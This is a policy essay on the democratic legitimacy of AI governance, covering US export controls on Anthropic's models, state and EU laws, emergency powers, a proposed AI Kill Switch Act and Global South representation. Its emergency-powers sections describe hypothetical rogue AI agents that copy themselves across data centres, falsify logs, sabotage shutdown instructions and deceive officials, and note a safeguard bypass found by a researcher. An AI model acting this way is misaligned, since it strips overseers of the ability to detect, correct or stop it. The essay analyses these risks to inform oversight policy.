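On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. The company had just released Claude Fable 5, a version of Claude Mythos 5 that it had blocked from cybersecurity tasks. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. It threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on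 top AI models*, which describes a copy that Bloomberg News obtained.

The likely reason for the controls, according to Reddie (2026), *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, is that an Amazon researcher had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and Amazon's chief executive had told officials. Anthropic called the controls disproportionate. It said it couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June he lifted the controls, after Fable 5 had been unavailable for nineteen days.

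Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and a regulation about foreign military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. Congress passed the Act as part of a defence bill, by 359 votes to 54 in the House and 87 to 10 in the Senate. The Act lets the department control emerging technologies that are essential to national security, including by telling a company that it needs a licence. The letter therefore had some democratic authority.

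But the Act is about exports, and Mondaq's lawyers call it novel to treat a model as a controlled item and access to it as an export. The Act also calls for the government to identify such technologies through a process that includes public comment. It exempts decisions under it from the usual rules for challenging an agency in court. A company in Anthropic's position could still argue that the department had violated the Constitution or exceeded the Act, but such cases are hard to win. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, therefore slightly overstates the problem when it says such a company cannot turn to the courts. Anthropic did sue over a different measure, the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk.

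On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman said that the government had requested this and called it "bad news". The administration approved a broad release about two weeks later. In *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". His *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues in more detail that no single step created a licence, but that a company that has watched the government take a rival's products off the market will treat a request as an order.

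Neither OpenAI nor the government has said there was a threat, so the evidence of coercion is circumstantial. It is still fairly strong, because the two events were only two weeks apart. Critics who seldom agree, such as the Cato Institute and the left-leaning Center for American Progress, have also reached similar conclusions. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the defence think tank RUSI, says the question of who may use these models has moved out of open politics in a "quiet relocation".

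Voters had some say over the administration's reluctance to regulate AI, because Trump campaigned on repealing President Biden's AI order and then repealed it. They had no say over licensing, which he ruled out in writing ten days before Lutnick's letter. The administration's interventions therefore had a weaker electoral mandate than its inaction, whichever was the better policy.

### Congress and the states

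Congress made its clearest decision on AI on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The Senate's vote didn't make the order unlawful, but Trump was pursuing much the same aim that 99 senators had refused to support.

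The administration has also put direct pressure on states. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that a frontier AI safety bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Fiefia then won a primary against a sitting state senator with 69.5% of the vote, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one after xAI and the Justice Department sued but before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

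Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). A House draft in June would have frozen state AI laws for three years, and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against it. The narrower FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would cover models whose training takes more than 10^26 operations and stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. In November, Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Congress had passed no law on frontier model safety by the end of that month.

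The elections of 3 November gave Democrats majorities of 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Lau, Frame and colleagues write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy". In the exit poll behind this claim, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That is a mandate to act, but it doesn't show which policies voters want. Voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures in rare direct public votes on AI policy, but these measures only restricted data centres.

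States have done more. California's law of September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill in June, which would have forbidden the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to drop the prohibition and bring the law closer to California's. It takes effect in 2027. Illinois legislators have passed laws on particular uses of AI, one against discriminatory hiring software and another that bans AI therapists.

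Legislatures passed all these laws, the texts are public, and companies can contest them in court. But the California and New York laws mostly require disclosure. They let the public learn what a developer plans without giving anyone the power to stop it.

### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union's AI Act has the fullest legislative mandate of any rules on frontier AI. The elected European Parliament passed it by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024, and ministers from the member states approved it in May. It has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and those whose models took more than 10^25 operations to train must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to ask a developer to withdraw a model, and to fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue if it refuses. The maximum fine for a company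 with revenue of $50 billion is therefore $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The developer can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice.

The European Parliament's vote for the EU AI Act gave a weaker mandate for governing frontier AI than it suggests. The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and negotiators added them after ChatGPT appeared. Most of the practical detail is in a code of practice that independent experts drafted in 2025. Members of the Parliament never voted on the code, and Meta declined to sign it. The Act also excludes military and national security uses, and it applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market. A developer that trained a superintelligence in Texas and kept it for its own use could avoid most of the Act.

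Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation of the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. It won a large majority, but the government has not introduced a bill to do this. The government's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers and can't demand access or block a release. In 2026 the House of Lords debated a moratorium on superintelligence. The Lords are unelected and their debates don't bind ministers, but few national parliaments have discussed whether anyone should build superintelligence.

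In China, the Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies issued rules for generative AI in 2023, after publishing a draft for comment. A company whose public chatbot could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the service, so in effect it needs a licence. The rules cite laws passed by the National People's Congress, whose members don't face competitive elections. Companies can sue agencies in principle, but the courts answer to the Communist Party. Unlike the White House with its framework, China has published the rules its companies must follow, but this doesn't give Chinese citizens any way to change them.

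| Decision | Who took it | Legal basis | Did a legislature vote? | Are the terms public? | Can a court review it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, 2026 | Trump and six executives | None | No | Yes | Nothing to enforce |
| Super Intelligence Force, 2026 | Trump | Presidential authority | No | Only in part | It has no known powers to review |
| Review of new models, 2026 | Trump and federal agencies | Executive order | No | Order yes, framework no | The order creates no enforceable rights |
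| Controls on Anthropic, 2026 | Commerce Secretary | 2018 export law | On the law, not on this use | The press obtained the letter | Barely |
| Order against state AI laws, 2025 | Trump | Executive order | No, and the Senate had rejected a similar ban | Yes | Yes |
| California and New York laws, 2025 | Legislatures and governors | State statutes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Parliament and member states | EU regulation | Yes, but not on the code of practice | Yes | Yes |
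| British model testing | Ministers | Agreements with companies | No | Only in part | Little to review |
| Chinese generative AI rules, 2023 | Government agencies | National laws | On those laws, by an uncompetitive body | Yes | In principle |

### Three kinds of mandate gap

Some decisions never came before an elected body. The clearest examples are companies' choices to start, pause or resume training. The American accord and review framework are also examples because Congress considered neither, although an elected president approved both. Putting such decisions to a vote could remedy this.

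Other decisions rest on laws that were too vague to settle them. A senator in 2018 could foresee that the Commerce Department might use the export law to stop a firm from sending chip designs to China, but could hardly have foreseen that it would lead to Americans losing access to a chatbot. The EU's term "systemic risk" is also vague, but the AI Act at least specifies the kind of model it covers and the body that decides. Legislatures have to delegate, and the useful test is whether a voter who read the law could have guessed what officials might do with it. Clearer criteria would help, as would requiring the legislature to renew the power every few years.

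Legislators may also vote without knowing what they are deciding. The European Parliament voted before any model could do what Mythos does. American senators have had to write to the administration for information about its framework. If Congress endorsed the framework now, most members would not know what they had approved. This problem is the hardest to fix because the companies and a few security agencies hold most of the relevant information. Legislators would need to see incident reports and the results of independent tests before voting.

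### The defence of executive decisions

Legislatures often authorise officials in advance, as they do with central banks, so Lutnick can say that Congress gave him his power and can take it back. In practice that would be difficult, because the president can veto a repeal and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. The new Democratic majorities are 11 votes short of two-thirds in the Senate and 31 short in the House. A president can therefore keep a power that most legislators would no longer grant him.

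Speed is a better argument. If the flaw in Fable 5 was as dangerous as officials feared, they needed to act within days, and the FRONTIER Act was still pending four months after its introduction. Clayton goes further and treats speed in development as a form of safety. "The risk of not being first is high," he said, as quoted in The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*. Some secrecy is reasonable too, since publishing the tests would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. But neither reason explains why the government can't publish its deadlines, general criteria or the names of participants. Conner, one of the harshest critics, accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, and says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants disclosure, access to the courts and a way for Congress to overrule the president. So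 the disagreement is mostly about what happens after the first few days.

Wealthy donors can also capture a vote. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state AI laws, raised about $125 million in 2025. Its donors included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Brockman's wife. By February 2026 Meta had committed about $65 million to state races, and Anthropic had given $20 million to a group that favours regulation. These sums total about $210 million nine months before the election, so the final figure was probably higher. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's law. Legislators elsewhere could reasonably conclude that they might lose their seats if they regulate AI.

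Still, the money didn't stop the data centre measures from passing or keep AI out of the campaign. Lobbying is also at least as much of a problem for executive decisions. The Brockmans gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports Trump, and a year later Brockman signed the accord for OpenAI. That doesn't show that the Brockmans got anything in return. But a company that wants a favourable review under the framework has to persuade only a few officials, who don't have to give their reasons, whereas weakening a bill requires persuading many legislators who vote in public.

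## Emergency powers in an AI crisis

Even people who want legislatures to govern AI usually accept that officials may have to act first in a crisis. An AI system that has begun copying itself onto other people's computers could do most of its damage within hours, while a legislature needs days to meet and usually months to pass a law. Constitutions address this by specifying in advance who may act without first asking the legislature. A president who follows such a rule therefore has a better claim to act than the company in the running case, which nobody had authorized to act.

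But the rule gives leaders a reason to look for emergencies. In 1952 the US Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills to keep them working during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson guessed that the framers had left general emergency powers out of the constitution because they suspected that such powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

### Who declares an emergency

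For about three centuries the Roman republic met sudden dangers by appointing a dictator. At the Senate's request, a consul named someone else to the post to carry out a particular task within six months. According to tradition, Cincinnatus left his farm in 458 BC, rescued a trapped army and resigned after about two weeks. The system worked as long as nobody could appoint himself or extend his own term. It failed once generals had armies loyal to them personally. Sulla took the office in 82 BC without a time limit, and Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

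The German jurist Carl Schmitt claimed in *Political Theology* (1922) that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception, meaning whoever decides that an emergency exists and what to do about it. He thought that laws can't list every danger in advance, so in an emergency somebody has to decide without a law to follow. By Schmitt's definition, the company in the running case is sovereign, because it alone judged that the race was an emergency and then ended it.

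Schmitt, who joined the Nazi party in May 1933, was right that lawmakers can't foresee everything. Few in 2020 would have listed AI agents breaking into another company's servers as a type of disaster. But it doesn't follow that the person who declares an emergency must also run it, or that nobody else can end it. Germany's Weimar constitution let the president suspend basic rights by decree. Hitler's government got such a decree the day after the Reichstag fire of February 1933, and it stayed in force until 1945.

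In *The Law of the Exception* (2004), John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino stressed that the Romans separated the power to declare an emergency from the power to deal with it. They also observed that established democracies now rarely use their constitutional emergency clauses. Their legislatures instead pass ordinary statutes that give the executive special, supposedly temporary powers. This keeps legislators and judges involved, but a statute can easily remain in force after the danger has passed. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and its parliament extended it six times. The state of emergency ended two years later, after parliament had written several of the emergency police powers into ordinary law.

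Bruce Ackerman's *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) proposes making a state of emergency harder to extend the longer it lasts. The president could act alone for about a week, or two if Congress wasn't sitting. A simple majority of Congress could then continue the emergency for two or three months. After that, it would take 60% to add two months, 70% to add two more, and 80% for every later extension. Ackerman would also give opposition members a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency.

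South Africa's constitution has a milder version of Ackerman's rule. Extending a state of emergency beyond 21 days takes a majority of the National Assembly, and each later extension takes 60%. When Covid arrived in March 2020, the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute. A minister extended the state of disaster for two years without needing those votes. So Ackerman's rule would work only if leaders had no easier law to use.

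### What American law allows

American presidents face looser limits. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president alone decides that an emergency exists. Goitein, in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, counts 137 legal provisions that his declaration makes available, including powers to freeze assets and to take over or shut down communications facilities. A declaration lasts a year, and he can renew it as often as he likes. The one President Carter issued over Iran in 1979 is still in force. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution, and he needs only 34 senators to sustain the veto. At the last stage of Ackerman's rule, 21 senators could end an emergency by opposing it.

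Few of these powers fit a rogue AI. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets a president block transactions, but only to meet a threat that comes largely from abroad, so it might not cover a system built in California and running in Ohio. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president make companies put national security orders ahead of commercial ones, which is more useful for producing things than for shutting them down. The AI executive order that Trump repealed used this act to make developers report their largest training runs.

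State governors may have more direct power. According to the Cato Institute, many state statutes define a disaster broadly enough to include any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. These statutes often let a governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property. Nobody has tested whether these powers include taking over a data centre to stop a program.

### Cutting the power

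People often assume that somebody could simply pull the plug. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do it fast. They describe a ladder of responses, from the most precise to the crudest:

1. The developer or its customer monitors the system.
2. They cut its network access and cancel its passwords.
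3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data centre's operator switches off the machines.
5. Officials force network companies to disconnect the site.
6. Officials or the utility cut off the electricity.

Each step can fail. For example, a developer can't shut down copies on machines it doesn't control, and in two recent events backup generators kept data centres running after the centres lost their grid connection. Officials would also have to find the system, which could be at any of many small sites because running a model takes much less computing power than training it. Colgan and colleagues add that a capable system would try to make several steps fail at once, for instance by deceiving the people who would order the shutdown.

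Their conclusion applies to a middle range of danger. They think officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency. If an agent can move to new machines faster than officials can detect it and issue an order, cutting the power is unlikely to work. Between these extremes, when a moderately dangerous system is running on machines that officials can identify, the realistic route is through the courts, which takes time. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that grid law does not provide for disconnecting an industrial site urgently.

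In an emergency, the federal Energy Department can require almost any temporary change to how the electricity system operates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act*. But officials use this power to keep the electricity on. During the heat waves of 2026, Spotlight PA (2026) reports, the department let grid operators push data centres onto their own backup generators, which relieved the grid but left the computers running.

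### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to give the government some of the emergency authority it lacked. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, large developers would have to keep the ability to slow, restrict or shut down their models. The homeland security secretary could order them to do so after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred, such as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, or unintended AI behaviour causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The order would have to be proportionate. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and later go to a federal appeals court, but it would have to obey in the meantime or risk fines of up to $20 million a day.

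As of 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted it passed before that Congress ended on 3 January, after which its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the break-in that prompted it. It also applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and to operators that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. In an example from Colgan and colleagues, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed frontier model for cyber operations, and the resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, while giving the firm falsified logs. The bill would probably not apply, because the firm is likely to earn too little and the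 developer has no control over the adapted copy.

The secretary would both declare the incident and issue the order, so the bill also lacks the Roman separation of powers. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, said the power was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an intrusion. FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that Senator John Kennedy wants the companies to hold the switch. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI already aims to build "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Such a system could react faster than any official, but a switch that only the company controls won't help if the company doesn't want to use it.

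### The Defense Production Act and Nvidia

Officials can also use an emergency law as a threat. Jensen Huang resigned as head of the chipmaker Nvidia on 12 November, during a scandal over an affair and suspected Chinese espionage. According to Lau and colleagues, the board said on 17 November that it didn't intend to bring him back, but it had reinstated him by 23 November, after Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors.

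The Washington Post then reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy had discussed using the Defense Production Act as leverage over Nvidia's board. The Act doesn't explicitly let a president choose a company's chief executive. But the government could have made Nvidia shift production to military projects, which would have hurt its profits, according to Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law*. A Pentagon official said the conversations "never happened" (Cook, 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*).

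Outsiders can't tell whether the discussions took place, because an official denial contradicts the anonymous sources. Trump said he had "convinced" the board. The report is plausible partly because Anthropic said in February that the Pentagon had threatened to use the same law against it to make it drop its limits on military use of Claude. A threat like this is harder to check than an order because it gives a court nothing to review and Congress no declaration to end.

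### The evidence on abuse

Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney's *Autocratization by Decree* (2021) studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that democracy was 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. If a country otherwise had a 4% chance of decline in a given year, an emergency would raise it to 7%. Part of the difference probably comes from the kind of country that declares an emergency. A leader who already means to weaken the courts has a reason to declare one, and the wars and uprisings that prompt emergencies also damage democracy themselves.

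In March 2020, Hungary's parliament let Viktor Orbán rule by decree with no end date. It ended this arrangement in June but also passed a law giving the government similar powers in a health crisis. In May 2022, Orbán declared a new emergency over the war in Ukraine.

Trump declared nine national emergencies in the first eight months of his second term, by Goitein's count, about five times the rate of Biden, who declared 11 in four years. Goitein, who directs a programme at the Brennan Center, a legal institute critical of Trump, argues that almost all of the nine served to get around Congress. Her evidence includes Trump's remark when he declared an emergency in 2019 to pay for a border wall: "I didn't need to do this." She also faults Biden, who tried to use emergency powers to forgive student debt after Congress had failed to act.

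Goitein reports that House leaders have blocked votes on ending the national emergencies Trump declared, and that courts seldom question whether an emergency exists. Courts have been stricter about what an emergency allows the president to do. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that IEEPA doesn't authorise tariffs, about ten months after Trump used it to impose them on most of the world.

Many states changed their emergency laws after the pandemic. The Cato Institute describes how Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely. Pennsylvania's voters limited declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them, and Kentucky and Ohio passed limits of their own. Cato complains that these reforms came after governors had used the powers, so people judged the reforms along party lines. That is a good argument for limiting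 emergency powers before an AI crisis happens.

### The first 72 hours

Suppose a large developer has licensed a model to a smaller firm, which runs it as an agent in a rented data centre. At 8 p.m. on a Friday, an engineer at the developer finds signs that the agent has copied itself to a second data centre in another state and has been rewriting its logs. Nobody has been harmed so far.

In the first hour, the developer shuts down the copies on its own machines. It needs nobody's permission to do this, and no evidence beyond the engineer's word. But it can't reach the copies at the two data centres.

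By hour 6 the developer has called both operators. One switches off the machines, but the other refuses because its customer pays on time and the customer's logs show nothing wrong. Governments may not know yet. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, and shortens this to 24 hours only if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

By hour 12 the developer has called Washington. The president could declare a national emergency that night, but that would give him no clear power to switch off a particular computer. The Commerce Department could restrict exports of the model, as it did with Anthropic's in June, but that wouldn't affect a copy already running in the country. Under the AI Kill Switch Act the secretary could send an order to the developer, but the developer has already done what it can. The governor of the second state could declare a disaster and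 try to take over the building, based on a phone call from a company elsewhere.

By hour 24, government lawyers are in front of a federal judge. Judges can move quickly, and in April 2021 one let the FBI delete malicious code from hundreds of private computers before telling their owners. But the judge needs sworn evidence, and nearly all of it comes from the developer. If she signs an order at hour 30, officers could be at the data centre by hour 36, trying to identify the right machines among thousands.

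If officials haven't shut the system down by hour 48, they may ask the utility to cut the power. The utility will want a legal order that covers the request, and the backup generators have fuel for a day or more. By hour 72, a third copy of the system may be running abroad, or investigators may have found that the culprit was an ordinary hacker with a stolen password.

If the president declared a national emergency on that first night, it would probably still be in force long after the investigation ended. The table compares it with one under Ackerman's rule and the limits the Cato Institute proposes. Cato wrote its limits for governors, but they would also suit a president. The dates assume that Congress first votes on day 7 and that each extension lasts 60 days.

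| | Present law | Cato's limits and Ackerman's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act | The president | The president, alone for 7 days |
| On what finding | His own | An independent technical body's finding about a specific incident |
| Who reviews it | Courts, mostly on what he does under the declaration | Congress, through committees the opposition controls, and the courts |
| Day 30 | Continues without a vote | Continues if a majority agreed by day 7 |
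| Day 90 | Continues without a vote | Continues if 60% agreed by day 67 |
| What ends it | The president, or two-thirds of both chambers | Any failed vote; from day 187, 21 senators are enough |

On day 67, Ackerman's rule would require 261 votes in the House and 60 in the Senate. The new Democratic majorities are two votes short in the House and four short in the Senate, so neither party could continue the emergency alone. Cato would also require new evidence for each renewal and bar the most sweeping tools, such as commandeering property. That bar would prevent the governor in the example from taking over the data centre, though that may be the fastest lawful way to reach the machines. A narrower power to switch off identified equipment would be enough.

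Cato argues that a laboratory's internal warning shouldn't be enough without an independent finding, but little other evidence is available in the first hours of an emergency. A better rule would require more evidence the longer the emergency lasts. Suppose that a shutdown costs $200 million a day and would prevent $20 billion of damage if the warning is true. Three days would cost $600 million, which is worth paying if the warning has more than a 3% chance of being true. A thirty-day shutdown would need a chance above 30%, and a ninety-day shutdown one above 90%. A company's unverified warning could therefore justify a three-day shutdown but not a ninety-day one.

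This calculation fails if the feared damage is human extinction, because almost any probability would then justify a shutdown of any length. An official who wanted a shutdown would only have to claim that extinction was possible, so the time limits shouldn't depend on how grave officials say the danger is.

### An emergency without a clear end

The end of an AI crisis is harder to confirm than the end of a flood, because nobody can prove that no copy of a model survives somewhere. On day 187 officials could honestly report that the danger remained. Temporary orders tend to continue even in simpler cases. In May 2025 the Energy Department ordered a Michigan coal plant that was about to close to keep running for 90 days, and by July 2026 it had extended the order four times, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (2026).

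Ackerman's rule deals with this by letting votes decide when an emergency ends, regardless of the danger. But he designed it for terrorist attacks, after which alarm usually fades, whereas the danger from AI could be growing when 21 senators let the powers lapse. Those senators might have good reasons, or the company might have lobbied them.

One option is to let powers to enter buildings, seize machines or suspend laws lapse on Ackerman's schedule. A ban on running one named model could continue under an ordinary statute, with a hearing for the company and published reasons. Ferejohn and Pasquino's warning applies here, so the statute would also need an expiry date.

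Evidence is a harder problem, because most of it belongs to the company concerned. The company may play down an incident to protect its revenue, or exaggerate one that involves a rival. It may also be honestly mistaken, if the AI system has falsified the logs. The Kill Switch Act would require developers to preserve the model and its records and let officials inspect them, but only after an order. Inspectors already working inside the company could check a warning within hours, and they would know what the company's records normally look like.

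Congress would need the same information before it voted on day 7. Members of the House have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Lau and colleagues describe as a rapid-response body that will assess the causes of incidents. But a caucus can't compel anyone to hand over documents. A proposal described on Congressman Ted Lieu's website would give the department 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious incidents. Legislators would then have about five days to question the company and the inspectors before deciding whether the president could keep using emergency powers.

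## International representation and the claims of the Global South

If a copy of a runaway AI system turned up in Barbados, the government there would know even less about it than Congress would. The company that built the system would be in another country, under laws that Barbadians had no part in writing, and Barbados has no inspectors who could check the company's account. Most governments are in the same position. This is a central complaint of the Global South, the name that the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific use for themselves at the UN. Their representatives ask for a voice in decisions about AI, a share of its benefits, and the capacity to judge AI systems for themselves. Speeches often combine these claims, but the arguments for them differ, and a country could win one without the others.

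### Who has been in the room

In 2024 an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General examined membership in seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* reports that seven countries were parties to all of them and 118, mostly in the Global South, were parties to none. A UN press release quoted in IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity* warned that AI's effects "risk being imposed on most people" without their having any say.

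The choice of initiatives shaped the result. One was a statement by ministers of the G7, a group of seven rich countries, so only G7 members could have been party to all seven initiatives. The count also left out a 2021 UNESCO recommendation on the ethics of AI and two 2024 UN General Assembly resolutions, which nearly every government had a chance to shape. The 118 countries were therefore missing from the smaller groups but not from every discussion, though the governments with the leading AI companies held much of their discussion in those groups.

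The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to every member state, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The co-chairs' summary, the closest thing to an official record, gives 163 country delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) gives nearly 170 states. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reprints the UN's own report). That claim is too strong, since the General Assembly had adopted its 2024 AI resolutions by consensus. If he meant forums of this kind, about two-thirds of the delegations were newcomers.

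Attendance is a low standard for representation, because the Dialogue makes no decisions. The Dialogue would rank no higher on the Democracy Levels scale than the panels AI companies have run.

### Voice

At a Security Council session on AI in September 2026, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei urged governments to work together. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the session that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" (*At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*, The Straits Times, 2026). John Briceño, prime minister of Belize, warned that badly governed AI could leave such countries "dependent on technologies and rules designed elsewhere". India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, asked the Global South to use its existing platforms so that "our concerns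 do not get deprioritised", according to Outlook India.

The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, counted 135 leaders who raised AI at that year's General Assembly, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), which republishes a UN report. When the debate closed, its chair had put the number at 128 delegations.

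The argument for giving the Global South a voice rests on the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. A superintelligence that escaped human control would endanger people in Kinshasa as much as people in San Francisco, whether or not the Congo had contributed anything to it. Poor countries may be more vulnerable to smaller harms, because they have fewer people to repair the damage. Gill, citing the World Bank, said that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six.

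Gill also told the journalist Goldberg that risks don't come only from a few laboratories in the United States and China, but can arise wherever people use AI without safeguards or an understanding of local conditions. That is true, but it creates a problem for the claim to a voice. A government already has considerable power over how its own hospitals use AI, but almost none over whether a foreign laboratory begins a dangerous training run. A summit can spend all its time on hospitals and do nothing about the training run.

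Guterres opened the July meeting by calling AI an experiment on society "without a plan, and without consent" (UN Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* (2026)). Letting the people affected speak is not the same as getting their consent, and the Swedish research suggests that it may not even win much acceptance.

### Benefit

The claim to a share of the benefits has two main grounds, past contribution and need. The Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement* (2026) relies heavily on contribution. These civil society groups argue that communities in the South supply the low-paid labour that trains AI models, as well as minerals, land, energy and water, without the power to shape the industry or benefit from it. They conclude that the emerging AI order "lacks legitimacy". In one well-known case, a contractor paid Kenyan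 workers less than $2 an hour to label violent and sexual text for OpenAI.

A seller normally has no further claim once the buyer has paid. A farmer who sells wheat to a bakery, for example, doesn't own part of the bakery. The groups can reply that payment settles the matter only if the terms were fair, and that workers with few other jobs available were in a poor position to bargain. That is a good argument for higher wages, royalties and compensation for damage, but a weaker one for a permanent share of the profits from superintelligence.

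Countries also contribute very different amounts to AI. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, though much more of it goes into batteries than into AI hardware, while Belize contributes almost no minerals. Countries whose languages barely appear in the training data have contributed the least text, and the models work worst for their people. A fund that paid out by contribution would therefore pay little to many of the people who need it most.

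Need is the better ground for a share of future profits, but nobody knows how much AI would help. The World Bank said in August that developing countries could gain a century's worth of development in a decade if they acted quickly on electricity, connectivity and skills. The International Monetary Fund said in July that AI could add about 4% to Sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years, under the right conditions. The region has lately grown by about 4% a year, so the IMF's estimate amounts to about one extra year of growth. Under either estimate, an agreement to share AI models would do little for a clinic without reliable electricity.

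People could also claim compensation for losses. Many Indians and Filipinos earn a living doing office work for foreign companies, and AI may soon do that work more cheaply. Their claim wouldn't depend on having helped build the systems, and it would grow as the systems improved.

### Capacity

A government can hardly give informed consent to an AI system if it can't find out what it is agreeing to, but it needn't do all the testing itself. Many poor countries can't fully assess a new vaccine themselves, and they rely partly on the World Health Organization to check its quality and safety. This is acceptable because the organisation doesn't sell vaccines and its member states govern it. A shared AI tester could check for dangers that are the same everywhere, such as a model's ability to design a pathogen, provided that it was independent of the developers and their governments.

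Finding other dangers requires local testers. According to the UN's scientific panel on AI, models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A London laboratory that tests a chatbot only in English won't discover whether it gives dangerous medical advice in Haitian Creole. Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations* reports that the UN has a network of 27 centres for building AI capacity in five regions. Centres like these could run such tests if they had the money and access to the models.

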